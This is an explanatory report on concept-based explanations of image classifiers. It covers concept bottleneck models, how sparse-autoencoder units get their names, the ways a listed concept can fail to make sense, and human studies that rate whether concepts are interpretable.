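# Judging whether the concepts behind an image classifier's decision make sense to people

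## What is a concept-based explanation of a single image?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "football field" or "boathouse". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which get from pixels to a class through many layers of arithmetic that no person can read. A concept-based explanation of one such decision lists, in ordinary words, the concepts that most raised the score of the chosen class. For a football field, these might be "stadium" and "crowd". An attribution map, the older kind of explanation, marks the pixels that raised the score, but the viewer has to work out what the network detected there.

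Each word in the list is attached to a number inside the classifier that is high for some images and low for others. The number is called the concept unit, and the word is called the concept name. Many systems produce the unit and the name separately, so a sensible unit can have a poor name.

### From image to concepts to class

The concept bottleneck model (CBM) produces such lists most directly. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term for an older idea and wrote the model as f(g(x)). A network g takes the image x and gives a score to each concept, and a second function f computes the answer from those scores alone. The scores are the "bottleneck" because all the information the model uses about the image has to pass through them. One of the paper's models graded arthritis in knee x-rays using clinical concepts such as bone spurs. A radiologist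 who sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact in the x-ray can correct that one score, and the grade changes to match.

In most later CBMs, f is a weighted sum. Write a(k) for the activation of concept unit k on the image, meaning how strongly the unit responds, and w(k, c) for the weight that connects concept k to class c. Then

logit(c) = a(1) × w(1, c) + a(2) × w(2, c) + … + a(K) × w(K, c)

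where K is the number of concepts. The logit is the raw score of a class before the model converts scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Each term of the sum is a contribution:

contribution of concept k to class c = a(k) × w(k, c)

A local explanation sorts these terms for one image and one class and shows the largest, often five of them.

The table gives an example. The five names come from a real explanation that a 2024 model, described below, gave for an image of a football field, but all the numbers are invented.

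| Concept name | Activation | Weight for "football field" | Contribution | Share of a logit of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nfl | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 32% |
| stadium | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 20% |
| soccer | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 12% |
| crowd | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 9% |
| districts | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Sum of the five | | | 6.0 | 80% |

The missing 1.5 is the net effect of all the other concepts, some of which may lower the score. "Districts" has a larger weight than "soccer" or "crowd" but comes last because its activation on this image is weak. A concept can make the list through strong activation, a large weight, or a mix of the two, and readers cannot tell which from the names alone.

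When the logit is a plain weighted sum, a unit's contribution is also the exact amount the logit would fall if the unit were set to zero. In the invented example, setting "nfl" to zero lowers the logit from 7.5 to 5.1. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which a skin lesion classifier wrongly predicted basal cell carcinoma. "Clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" was among the concepts behind the error, and setting that one concept to zero switched the prediction to the correct class.

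Some models add a constant, called a bias, to each class's logit. The bias belongs to no concept, so the concepts' contributions sum to the logit minus the bias. Some models also allow negative concept scores. De Santis and colleagues print "NOT" before a concept with a negative score, because its absence then counts for or against the class.

A global explanation describes a whole class instead of one image. It can be obtained by averaging each concept's contribution over all the images of the class, or by reading the final weights directly. Explanations of single images can differ from the global one, so a concept can belong in the explanation of a class but not in that of a particular photograph. When the model from the football field example was applied to two photographs of junkyards, "corrosion" ranked first for both, but "car" came second for one and "tractor" for the other, matching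 what each picture contained.

### Where the concepts come from

Koh and colleagues took their concepts from human annotation. For the x-rays, they used 10 variables that radiologists assess when they grade a knee. For 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, they used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Such annotation gives every unit a name and a target before training starts. It also lets researchers measure how often the concept scores are right; on the birds, the average concept error was about 3%. But annotation is expensive and can be unreliable. The bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings, whatever its own photograph showed, so a concept score counted as correct can describe the species better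 than the image.

A language model is a cheaper source of concepts. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating model, for the most important features for recognising each class, things commonly seen around it, and broader categories that contain it. They then removed phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, concepts too close to a class name, and concepts that seemed absent from the training images. Removing concepts close to class names matters because a reader learns nothing from being told that an image was classified as a lemon because of the concept "lemon".

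Oikarinen and colleagues used CLIP to connect the surviving phrases to a classifier without human labels. CLIP is a pair of networks trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), the other does the same for a text, and the vectors of matching images and texts point in similar directions. CLIP can therefore estimate how well "green leaves" fits each training image. They trained each concept unit to follow CLIP's estimates and discarded units that followed them badly. A last layer with only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class then combined the remaining units' scores. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, the model had 4,505 concepts and classified about 72% of images correctly, against 76% for the ordinary network it was built from.

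In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write factual sentences about each class and selected a varied subset that distinguished the classes well. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) continues the label-free work and describes a related variant that also predicts where in the image each concept occurs.

A language model proposes concepts for a class without using the images, so the network may be unable to detect some of these concepts. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that the proposed concepts included "warm to the touch", which a photograph cannot show, and "medical report", which did not appear in the data.

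This is the reason to reverse the order and find the concepts the network already has before looking for words to describe them. Finding the words is harder than it looks. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) uses discovered concepts, but a person had to label each one by hand after inspecting the images that activated it most strongly. The paper gives this as its main limitation because it does not scale.

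### Discover-then-Name, step by step

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) automated both steps in *Discover-then-Name*. The football-field list comes from their model, DN-CBM, which is a clear example of the whole procedure, though newer methods exist.

The first step is discovery. CLIP's image network turns a picture into a vector x; in one version x has 1,024 entries, and a single entry usually responds to several unrelated things. Rao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on these vectors. An SAE is a small network that rewrites its input as a few active units out of a great many and then rebuilds the input from them:

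a = ReLU(E x), and x̂ = D a

Here E and D are tables of learned weights, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The vector a holds 8,192 units in this version, eight times as many as x has entries. Training minimises

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ × (sum of the activations in a)

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so the network learns to describe each image with only a few units, and λ sets the balance between the two. The hope is that a unit that has to be useful while rarely active will represent one recognisable thing. Rao and colleagues found that this often happens, though they note that sparsity does not guarantee it. They trained the SAE on CC3M, a large collection of captioned web pictures, without class labels, so the same units can be used for any later classification task.

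Next comes naming. Each unit k has its own column d(k) in the table D. If unit k alone were active, the rebuilt vector would point in exactly the direction of d(k), so this column is the unit's meaning written in CLIP's image space. CLIP places texts in the same space. Rao and colleagues therefore passed the 20,000 most frequent English words through CLIP's text network and gave each unit the word whose vector lies closest to d(k), measured by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the same direction. (Their printed equation has "arg min" of the cosine, which would choose the least similar word in the vocabulary. The text around it describes the closest match, so the equation should read "arg max".)

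This rule assigns every unit a word from the vocabulary, however poor the best match is. Rao and colleagues show two units that were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When they added those longer phrases to the vocabulary, the units got the right names. Removing "bridge" instead changed the names to "prague" and "lisbon", although the units themselves had not changed.

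For the last step, classification, Rao and colleagues froze the SAE and trained one weighted sum of the unit activations for each class, again with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. They left out the bias, so the contributions in DN-CBM add up exactly to the logit. The ReLU keeps every activation at zero or above, so a concept can count against a class only through a negative weight. On Places365, a dataset of scenes that includes the football field, the version built on a larger CLIP network reached 55.1% accuracy, the same as a weighted sum on the raw CLIP vectors. Unlike Oikarinen and colleagues, they did not filter out class names, and "cliffs" is among the top concepts for the class "cliff".

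To measure how much of a decision a short list covers, Rao and colleagues count how many concepts it takes to reach 90% of the logit. The invented football-field list reaches 80%, so it would need at least one more. De Santis and colleagues apply a stricter limit, retraining the final layer until, on average, five concepts make up 95% of the total contributions, ignoring minus signs. Under that limit, DN-CBM's accuracy on ImageNet was about 60%, while Rao and colleagues report 79.5% for the same CLIP network without it. A five-concept list from the more accurate model leaves out a good part of the contributions to its decision.

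De Santis and colleagues also name the units differently. DN-CBM works only on top of CLIP, because it needs a text network that shares the image network's space. De Santis and colleagues instead run an SAE on an ordinary classifier. They show GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, ten images that activate a unit and ten that do not, and ask it for a short description. They call this name "only a hypothesis" about the unit, so they do not use the SAE units in the final classifier. Instead, GPT-4.1 marks the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images, and they train a new set of units on those marks.

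### Exact contributions from any layer

In a CBM that ends in a weighted sum, the concepts come directly before that sum, so their contributions are easy to calculate. Earlier layers also hold concepts, often simpler ones such as colours and curves, but further layers that are not plain sums separate them from the class. Other methods approximate the importance of these earlier concepts, but Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built a classifier in which the contributions from any chosen layer add up exactly to the logit.

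Their starting point is the B-cos layer, a replacement for the usual building block of a network. An ordinary block multiplies its input by fixed weights, adds a bias and applies ReLU. A B-cos layer has no bias, and it scales each output by how well the input lines up with the weights (a power of the cosine between them). Its output can be written as

output = W(x) × x

where the table W(x) depends on the input x. For any given image, that table is just a set of numbers. Stack several such layers and the tables multiply into one, so that for this image the whole stack amounts to a single weighted sum. A constant anywhere in the chain would spoil the accounting, since it would add to the logit without belonging to any concept.

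Parchami-Araghi and colleagues then insert an SAE, also without biases, at the layer they want to explain. The later layers receive only the features that the SAE has rebuilt, so nothing can reach the logit except through the concept units. Each unit has an activation at every position in the image, and its contribution is the sum, over those positions, of activation times the weight for this image. In their example, a "yellow" unit in an early layer supplies 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". The same method can trace a unit's activation back to the pixels that produced it. In an ordinary CBM, people can inspect the final sum but not how the pixels lead to the concept scores. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 3%.

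An exact sum means less here than in a linear CBM, because the weights depend on the activations. Removing a unit also changes the weights of the others, so the logit may not fall by exactly the contribution listed. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the contributions by deleting concepts from the largest contribution downwards. The logit fell faster than when they ordered the deletions by either of two older measures of importance. Part of the early drop came from a few units that are active on every image, but the logit still fell faster when those units were protected from deletion.

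All of this concerns faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. The arithmetic does not ensure plausibility, which is whether a person finds the explanation convincing. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their units make no sense to people, even though those units' contributions are as exact as any others. They developed a separate score for how coherent a unit is.

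### What there is to judge

Someone who looks at "nfl, stadium, soccer, crowd, districts" beside a photograph could be judging several different things, and each calls for different evidence.

A judge can assess a concept unit without knowing its name by looking at its top-activating images, the ones on which it responds most strongly, and deciding whether they share a theme. If they do, the judge can then assess the name by comparing it with the same images. The two units called "bridges" would do well on having a shared theme but only moderately on how well the name fits.

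Whether a concept is present depends on the photograph. "Crowd" may be a coherent unit with an apt name and still be wrong for a picture of an empty field. A concept can also be related to the label without being visible, because that relation depends on the class. Nobody plays soccer on an American football field, yet the link between "soccer" and football is easy to see. Likewise, "infantry" was a reason for the label "trench" in the model of Rao and colleagues. They judge "districts" to be neither present nor related to the label, and describe it as incorrectly activated.

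A viewer judging the list as a whole may accept it despite one odd word, particularly if that word contributes only 7% of the logit, or may reject a list of five reasonable words because the obvious reason is missing.

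## In what ways can a contributing concept fail to make sense?

"Districts" looks out of place as a concept for a photograph of a football field, but the photograph and the word alone don't show what went wrong. The unit behind the word might respond to a jumble of unrelated images. It might also respond to something in the photograph, such as lines painted on grass, and have a bad name. The fault can also lie in how well the concept matches this image and class, or in the make-up of the whole list of concepts.

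Many of the cases below come from captions in which Rao and colleagues discuss individual explanations from their model. The model dates from 2024, so the cases illustrate kinds of failure but don't show how common each one is today.

### Units that lack one clear theme

A unit has no common theme when people cannot find anything that its top-activating images share. Rao and colleagues used one such unit, which their method had named "specified", as a practice example at the start of a survey. They told participants to expect a low rating for the images' consistency and "not applicable" for the accuracy of the name, because there was no theme to name. Participants saw the name and images together, but showing the images first would be safer because a name suggests what to look for.

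Units like this can be common. *FailSAE* (2026) trains SAEs to help predict when a vision-language model will make a mistake. It counts 117 activated units (23.8%) as meaningful in a standard SAE and 217 (44.1%) in its own version, so more than half of the units assessed in each did not qualify. The percentages imply that the counts covered only about 490 of the 49,152 units in each SAE.

A feature can have a theme that a viewer fails to find. In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that describes each bird species by a few features it shares with other species, and they point to a distinctive neck pattern on several black birds. Someone who has never noticed the pattern may see only an assortment of black birds. The researchers list as a limitation of their model that a feature may capture one concept that people have not yet named, and that nobody has a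 good way to tell such a feature from one that mixes several concepts.

A unit that mixes unrelated concepts is polysemantic. The word "unrelated" leaves room for argument, as the unit "conversation" in the model of Rao and colleagues shows. It responds to people facing each other in a crowd, to telephones and megaphones, and to an exhaust pipe. They call the telephones and megaphones tools for having conversations, which brings them under the same theme as the people. A judge who goes by appearance would see at least two themes. (Even a truly polysemantic unit may be informative if only one of its themes fits the image at hand.)

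The exhaust pipe probably matters less than it seems to. Rao and colleagues picked the images that activated the unit most strongly in each of four datasets, and the pipe comes from CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. When a dataset contains no good match, its top image may activate the unit only weakly. A judge therefore needs to see how strongly each image activated the unit, and needs enough images to sort into groups. An attribution map can help by showing whether the unit responded to the telephone or to the person holding it, but it can also mislead. On ImageNet, Norrenbrock and colleagues found that the map for one feature kept highlighting the same patch of the picture regardless of what it showed.

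### Wrong names and ambiguous names

A coherent unit can have a name that does not fit its images. In the mildest case, the name is too broad. Rao and colleagues show two units named "tree", one for Christmas trees and the other for trees in a field. Without "tree" in the vocabulary, the names became "ornaments" and "branches", which describe only parts of what the images show. The names "prague" and "lisbon" for the two bridge units fit even less well. Prague has a well-known arch bridge and Lisbon a well-known suspension bridge, so the names are not random, but a reader who sees only "prague" will think of a city.

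A unit's top-activating images don't always reveal that its name is wrong. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which the unit for a broad concept stays inactive on part of a narrower concept inside it. Suppose an SAE has one unit for dogs and another for Dalmatians. A photograph of a Dalmatian should activate both, but training penalises activity, so the SAE can reduce the penalty by leaving the dog unit off. The dog unit's top-activating images would still all show dogs, so the name "dog" would seem right. To find the gap, a judge would need pictures of dogs on which the unit is inactive.

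Longer names introduce other errors. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) used language models to write short phrases for the concepts they found in CLIP. As evidence that the method works, they present explanations of correct predictions. In one, the top concept for a Tibetan terrier, a long-haired dog without stripes, is "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". In another, the top concept for a bassoon is "a long-handled tool". This may be partly because of how the method computes scores. It rebuilds each image's vector as a weighted sum of the phrases' text vectors, and the search for the number of phrases starts at 650. A phrase can receive a large weight because it helps the sum match the image's vector, even if the image does not show what the phrase describes.

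An ambiguous name has more than one meaning, and the reader may pick the wrong one. "Pupil" could refer to a schoolchild, but the images for that unit in Rao and colleagues' model show eyes, so the meaning is clear. Without the images, ambiguity can affect an experiment. In a version of the model that separated land birds from water birds, "landing" was one of the five concepts for water birds. It could mean a bird coming down on the water or a place to tie up a boat. Rao and colleagues sorted the ten concepts into bird and non-bird concepts by reading their names, and they put "landing" with the non-bird ones. They also put "clic" there, which was one of the five concepts for land birds and is not an English word.

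A concept can also fail to make sense because the class name is ambiguous. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that the class "drake", a male duck, received the concepts "Rihanna", "Robbie" and "lyric" because the text network connected the word more strongly with the musician Drake than with the bird. For "african grey", a parrot, the leading concepts were "ethiopian" and "tanzania", which go with "african", and "purple" and "blue", which go with "grey". The paper attributes these errors to the vocabulary, the 20,000 most common English words, and reports far fewer of them with the concepts that Oikarinen and colleagues had generated for ImageNet. A judge can spot these cases by checking whether the odd concepts fit another meaning of the class name.

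### Concepts that do not fit the image or the label

A concept can also be coherent and well named but absent from the picture. Rao and colleagues' model classified an indoor bus station as an airport terminal, with "plane" among the top concepts, although the photograph contains no plane. It also classified a lagoon as a natural lake, with "canoeing" as the strongest concept, although there is no canoe. Rao and colleagues suspect that either CLIP or their own model had learned to associate planes with terminals and canoes with lakes, in which case the surroundings activated each concept's unit without the object being there.

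To tell that a concept is absent from a photograph, a judge needs to see the photograph large enough to make out small objects, and sometimes needs expert knowledge. When a classifier labelled a picture of a raceway "auto showroom", the top concepts included "chevelle", "corvette" and "mustang". Only someone who knows cars can say which of these models, if any, is in the picture.

Some concepts describe things that no picture could show, like "warm to the touch" for a skin lesion. Gong and colleagues' survey includes a foxglove explained by "is also known as the hollyhock" and "used in medicinal teas and tinctures". The first phrase is also false, because the hollyhock is a different plant.

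The opposite failure is a concept that is in the picture but has nothing to do with the label. "Forest" was another of the five concepts for land birds in the bird experiment. In a photograph of a sparrow among trees, the forest is visible, but a sparrow would be a land bird anywhere. Every land bird in the training data appeared against a land background, so "forest" may reveal a shortcut in the model, but that is separate from whether the word makes sense to a reader. To keep such concepts out, Gong and colleagues ask a language model to score each candidate from 1 to 10, with instructions to avoid "unrelated background", and keep only those that score above 6.

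Whether a concept is related also depends on which label the judge compares it with. Rao and colleagues show a picture of a water jug that their model classified as a lemon. A lemon is prominent in the picture, and the top concepts were "yellow", "fruits" and "balloons". These concepts look irrelevant to the true label, "water jug", but "yellow" and "fruits" are both visible and fit the predicted label, which makes the mistake easy to understand. Because an explanation accounts for the decision the model made, the predicted label is the right standard. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same standard, where the instructions for model judges ask whether the explanation justifies the predicted class "whether correct or incorrect".

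### Lists that repeat themselves

Two failures appear only when the judge compares a concept's name with the class name or with the other concepts in the list. The first is a concept that repeats the class name, such as "cliffs" for "cliff" or "harbor" for "harbor". These two examples come from explanations of whole classes, but the same words can also rank first for a single image. Such concepts are coherent, correctly named, visible and closely related to the label, so they pass every check on the concept itself, but they explain nothing. Rao and colleagues left them in because they wanted a bottleneck that does not depend on knowing the classes in advance.

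A filter that compares spellings will miss some concepts that repeat the class name. For example, Gong and colleagues show the concept "unique corona structures of Passiflora genus" for "passion flower", and Passiflora is the Latin name for passion flowers.

Forbidding the class name can also make explanations worse. Gong and colleagues told the model describing their images not to name the object. Volunteers rated the resulting explanations of food lower than those from Yang and colleagues' method, in which a language model described each food from general knowledge. Gong and colleagues suggest that cooked food is hard to describe by appearance alone, and that ingredients and cooking methods are more accurate concepts. Gong and colleagues' explanations scored higher on most of the other datasets.

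An explanation can also waste space on near-duplicate concepts. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) lists "baby", "cute girl" and "playing girl" among its failure cases because all three concepts captured similar content in one image. The three car models in the raceway explanation nearly have the same problem. In Gong and colleagues' survey, an explanation for a lorikeet, a small parrot, consists of "brightly colored plumage with green, blue, and red feathers", "stunning bird that is full of color" and "beautiful bird with a bright, colorful beak". Each description is reasonable, but together they give little more information than one would alone.

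Near-duplicates are hard to remove because the units or text vectors behind them are rarely identical. Gong and colleagues choose concepts one at a time and discard any that depend linearly on those already chosen. Write t for the text vector of a candidate and P for the projection onto the space spanned by the chosen vectors. The method computes

z = tᵀ(I − P)t

where I is the identity matrix. The value z is the squared length of the part of t that the chosen concepts cannot reproduce. The rule discards a candidate only if z is exactly zero. Two phrases for a colourful bird have similar but not identical vectors, so z is small and positive, and the second phrase survives. The method then picks whichever surviving candidate most improves the reconstruction of the images, which favours new information but does not rule out a near-synonym.

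### Odd concepts and the stories that rescue them

A concept can name an object that is absent from the picture and still make sense, because a network that works from appearance could plausibly respond to something that looks like the object. Rao and colleagues attribute the concept "toaster" for a photograph of a junkyard to the corroded surface in the picture, and "jaw", among the top concepts for a drink pitcher, to the shape of the pitcher's opening. "Balloons" helped lead the network to classify the water jug as a lemon because balloons and lemons have similar shapes.

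Rao and colleagues already knew the class, the picture and the concept when they wrote their captions, so they were explaining each result after the fact. They accept a concept if it names a visible object, resembles something visible, describes the scene in general terms, or is something people associate with the class, so few words would fail. For a brass memorial plaque, they accept "funeral" because memorial plaques have to do with the dead, but reject "truth", though someone could argue that a memorial records the truth about a person's life. "Districts" could be defended as easily, since school districts run many American football fields. These two defenses were invented for this report, and they took no more effort than the explanation about the toaster.

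A story deserves more trust if it predicts something the judge has not yet seen. If the "toaster" unit responds to corroded metal, it should also respond to rusty ships and old pipes, and less to a clean plastic toaster. An attribution map for the junkyard photograph should mark the rust. Judges could also check whether they accept concepts too easily by trying to justify concepts taken from another photograph's explanation. If those are as easy to justify as the real ones, then finding a justification is poor evidence that a concept makes sense.

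Judges seem to share only a loose standard for what is good enough. Karadag and colleagues asked people, mostly students, which of two explanations of the same image was more useful, or whether the two were equal. All three judges agreed on 283 of 900 comparisons (31%), and each gave a different answer on 109 (12%). Random choices among the three answers would produce full agreement about 11% of the time and three different answers about 22% of the time. The judges compared whole lists of concepts, which involves many small judgements, so these figures do not measure disagreement about single concepts.

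The judgment in a borderline case can also depend on how the question is worded. Gong and colleagues ask whether there is "a clear causal relationship between the explanation and the prediction", while Karadag and colleagues ask model judges whether concepts are "visually and semantically relevant" to the predicted class. "Infantry" is semantically relevant to the class "trench", since soldiers fight in trenches. But if the photograph shows no soldiers, it is hard to call the word visually relevant or a cause of the prediction.

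### An order of questions for a judge

A judge can tell most of these failures apart by asking four questions in a fixed order, the first about the unit and the last about the label.

| Question | Evidence | Failure if the answer is no | How often to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the unit coherent? | Activating images with their activations, name hidden | No theme, or several unrelated themes | Once per unit |
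| Is the name right? | The same images, with the name | Wrong or ambiguous name | Once per unit |
| Is the concept in the image? | The photograph, and an attribution map if there is one | Absent concept | For every image |
| Does the concept bear on the label? | The predicted class | Unrelated concept | Once per concept and class |

A comparison with the class name and with the other concepts in the list then picks out the repetitions.

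The verdict can depend on whether the judge looks first at the photograph or at the unit. Suppose the arch-bridge unit named "prague" contributes to classifying a photograph of an arch bridge in Spain. A judge who starts with the photograph sees no Prague and records an absent concept, which suggests that the unit responded to something that was not there. If the judge starts with the unit instead, they find that its images all show arch bridges, record a wrong name, and go on to judge "arch bridge", which is in the photograph and relevant to the label. The unit works properly, and the way to fix the name is to use a larger vocabulary.

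"Canoeing" is a less clear case for the lagoon, because Rao and colleagues do not show the images that activate this unit. Someone who starts with the label would probably accept the concept, since people canoe on lakes, while someone who starts with the photograph would reject it because there is no canoe. For someone who starts with the unit, the answer depends on which images activate it most. If they show calm lakes, some with canoes and some without, the name is too narrow and the photograph does contain what the unit detects. If nearly all of them show canoes, the name is right and the unit activated without a canoe in the photograph. The same uncertainty applies to "truth" and "districts", because calling either one incorrectly activated assumes that its name describes what the unit detects.

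Correcting a name during the evaluation does not help the person who reads the explanation, who still sees "prague" and is misled, however well the unit works. A study of what readers experience should therefore count the wrong name as a failure, while a developer who wants to repair the model needs to know that only the name is wrong.

Whether a concept appears in the image and whether it relates to the label should be answered separately, because one answer doesn't determine the other. A concept can be related to the label but absent from the image, like "plane" for the supposed airport terminal, or visible but unrelated, like "forest" for a sparrow among trees.

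## How do people judge whether one concept has a clear meaning?

To find out whether a unit is coherent, researchers usually show people the images that activate it most strongly. They then ask them to rate how clear the common theme is, pick the image that doesn't belong, pick another image that does, or name the theme in a word or two. The same unit can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

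### Rating scales

Rao and colleagues asked 22 people to rate 24 units. Fifteen were SAE units from their model DN-CBM, and the other nine were single entries of the raw CLIP vector, used as a baseline. For each unit, participants saw its name and a grid of twelve images, the top four from each of three datasets. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a concept that a person could understand, and then whether the name described that concept. Participants who had found no common concept could answer "not applicable" to the question about the name.

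The researchers wanted to include units with good and bad names, so they sorted all 8,192 SAE units by how closely each unit's direction matched the vector of its name. They drew five units at random from the 2,000 closest matches, five from the 4,192 in the middle and five from the 2,000 worst. They chose the baseline units in the same way, three from each group. (The printed sizes of the baseline groups add up to 1,224, but the CLIP vector has only 1,024 entries, so the middle group probably had 524 entries and not the 724 stated.)

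Participants found the SAE units much more coherent than the raw entries. In both sets, coherence fell as the match between unit and name got worse. This is expected if many of the badly matched units have no theme, since no word can fit them well. But a badly matched unit can still be coherent if the vocabulary lacks the right word. Participants rated some units high for coherence but low for the name. If the survey had asked a single question about both, these units would have looked much like units with no theme.

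The study is small, and its average doesn't represent the quality of the whole SAE because the middle group contains just over half of the units but made up only a third of the sample. The researchers also circulated the survey internally, so the participants may have been more used to such images than other people.

A more serious problem is that participants saw the names, which hint at what to look for. The baseline units got their names from a different method, CLIP-Dissect, which compares the images that activate a unit with the images that CLIP matches to each word. More helpful names could therefore explain some of the SAE's advantage in coherence.

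An earlier check also started with the concept's name. Yang and colleagues, who used sentences written by GPT-3 as concepts, measured what they called groundability. Annotators looked at the images that CLIP matched most strongly to a concept, and the score was the share of those images that the concept described. A low score means that CLIP and people understand the sentence differently. The score doesn't measure whether the images share some other theme.

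Parchami-Araghi and colleagues left names out of their study of FaCT. They sampled 100 units from an early layer and 100 from a late layer. They also sampled 60 channels (the network's own internal numbers) from the same kind of network without an SAE. For each question, participants saw a unit's top ten images and rated how interpretable and consistent the concept was, again from 1 to 5.

The researchers also tested whether attribution maps help. They made two versions of the question for each of the 200 SAE units, one with maps and one without, and no participant saw both versions for the same unit. With one question for each of the 60 channels, this gave 460 questions, which they divided into ten sets of 46. Thirty-eight volunteers completed the survey, so each question had about four answers, which is enough to compare large groups of units but too few to learn much about any single unit.

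Participants read in the instructions that a concept could be a colour, a pattern or something more complex, such as windows or sand on a beach, and that it could be easy to see but hard to name. In one practice example, the images seemed to share the colour black, but the maps marked only some of the black areas. The instructions presented this unit as uninterpretable because a unit for black should respond to all of the black areas. A map can therefore lead participants to lower a rating as well as raise it.

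Participants rated the SAE units much higher than the channels in both layers. Maps raised the ratings on average, particularly in the early layer, where the increase was about 0.5 points. One early-layer unit for upward-facing curves gained 2.5 points, and another for backgrounds gained 3. Early layers often detect simple patterns that occur in many kinds of objects. Without a map, someone looking at ten photographs that all contain a curve will probably look for an object that appears in all of them.

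The plot that compares ratings with and without maps covers only units that averaged 2.5 or less without them, so the average gain may not apply to early-layer units in general. Choosing units this way also exaggerates the gain. With only about four ratings per question, some units score low because they happened to get strict raters, and a second group would tend to rate those units higher even without maps. To remove this bias, the researchers could select the low-scoring units using one group's ratings and then compare two new groups, one with maps and one without.

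### Odd-one-out and matching tests

A rating has no correct answer, so researchers can't tell a participant who is too generous from one who has seen the theme. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) used tasks with correct answers. (They are a different group from the De Santis and colleagues who studied skin lesions.) They built a classifier that learns a small set of unnamed concepts while it learns to classify, and compared it with BotCL, an older model of the same type. Each of the 72 participants answered 18 questions, nine about each model.

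In the odd-one-out questions, participants saw five images, four from the same concept and one intruder, so a guess had a 20% chance of being right. If 72 people all guessed on one question, usually between about 11% and 29% of them would be right, so a score of 25% wouldn't show that they had seen a theme. Participants could also answer "none", which counted as wrong. Someone who chose "none" a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed would score 15% on average, so a score below 20% doesn't necessarily mean that the images were misleading.

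In the matching questions, participants saw four images of a concept and had to choose another that belonged with them. The wrong options came from other concepts in the same model. In the published example, the four images and the correct answer all show corals. This task tests whether a concept has a theme and whether it is distinct from the model's other concepts. If a model has three units for slightly different kinds of dogs, each may have an obvious theme, but participants will still have trouble matching a new picture of a dog to the right unit.

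The new model's largest accuracy gains over BotCL were 25% on the odd-one-out questions and 64% on the matching questions. If BotCL's concepts overlap a lot, that could explain the larger gain on matching, where overlap does more harm, but other factors, such as the choice of questions, could also explain it. If the 18 questions were split evenly among the study's three tasks (odd-one-out, matching and naming), each model had only three questions per task. Having many participants cannot make up for testing so few concepts.

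A correct answer also doesn't reveal which theme the participant saw. De Santis and colleagues point out that the intruder in their example is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. One participant might think the concept is "mammals" and another "light-coloured animals", and both would choose the right image. To tell these apart, the test would need a second question whose intruder is a light-coloured bird or a mammal with a black coat.

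### Free naming

Asking people to name the theme shows what they think it is. De Santis and colleagues had participants describe sets of images in one or two words, or write "no pattern" if they saw none. A language model then turned the answers into vectors, and the similarity of the vectors measured how far the participants agreed. Agreement was up to 0.35 higher for the new model than for BotCL, on a scale where identical answers score 1. (If the calculation included "no pattern", people who all saw nothing would count as agreeing perfectly.)

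*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combined naming with a harder matching task. For each class, a language model suggests phrases for visible features, such as "yellow beak", and a second model finds the parts of images that show them. Each concept is a direction inside the classifier, computed by averaging the classifier's internal vectors for image parts that show the feature and subtracting the average for parts that show other features.

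A study with 58 participants compared ConEx with ACE and MCD, two older methods that find concepts without starting from words. Each participant saw 15 test images from five ImageNet classes, each with one concept highlighted. They had to find that concept among five candidates, each represented by its ten most typical examples. All five candidates belonged to the same class, so recognising the animal or object was not enough. Participants also marked which candidates they recognised as concepts and described those in one or two words.

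| Method | Correct matches | Recognisable concepts | Similarity of descriptions, same concept | Similarity of descriptions, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34% | 62% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ConEx | 72% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

Participants could pick up to three candidates for each image, so the chance level for matching depends on the scoring. It is 20% for a single guess, but would be 60% if people always picked three and any correct pick counted.

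The two similarity columns compare people's descriptions using GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words that appear in similar contexts lie close together. "Ear" and "fur" may score fairly high although they describe different things, so a similarity of 0.41 is hard to interpret without the similarity for different concepts of the same class. The difference between the columns is only 0.07 for ACE and 0.08 for MCD, so two people's descriptions of the same concept were only slightly more similar than descriptions of different concepts. For ConEx the difference is 0.24.

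ConEx had an advantage in this comparison because its concepts began as phrases for visible features, so it isn't surprising that people recognised them more often. The result suggests that ConEx is good at finding example images for such phrases, but it doesn't show that the classifier itself divides images into these features. A method that reports what the network has learned may have to include concepts that people find strange.

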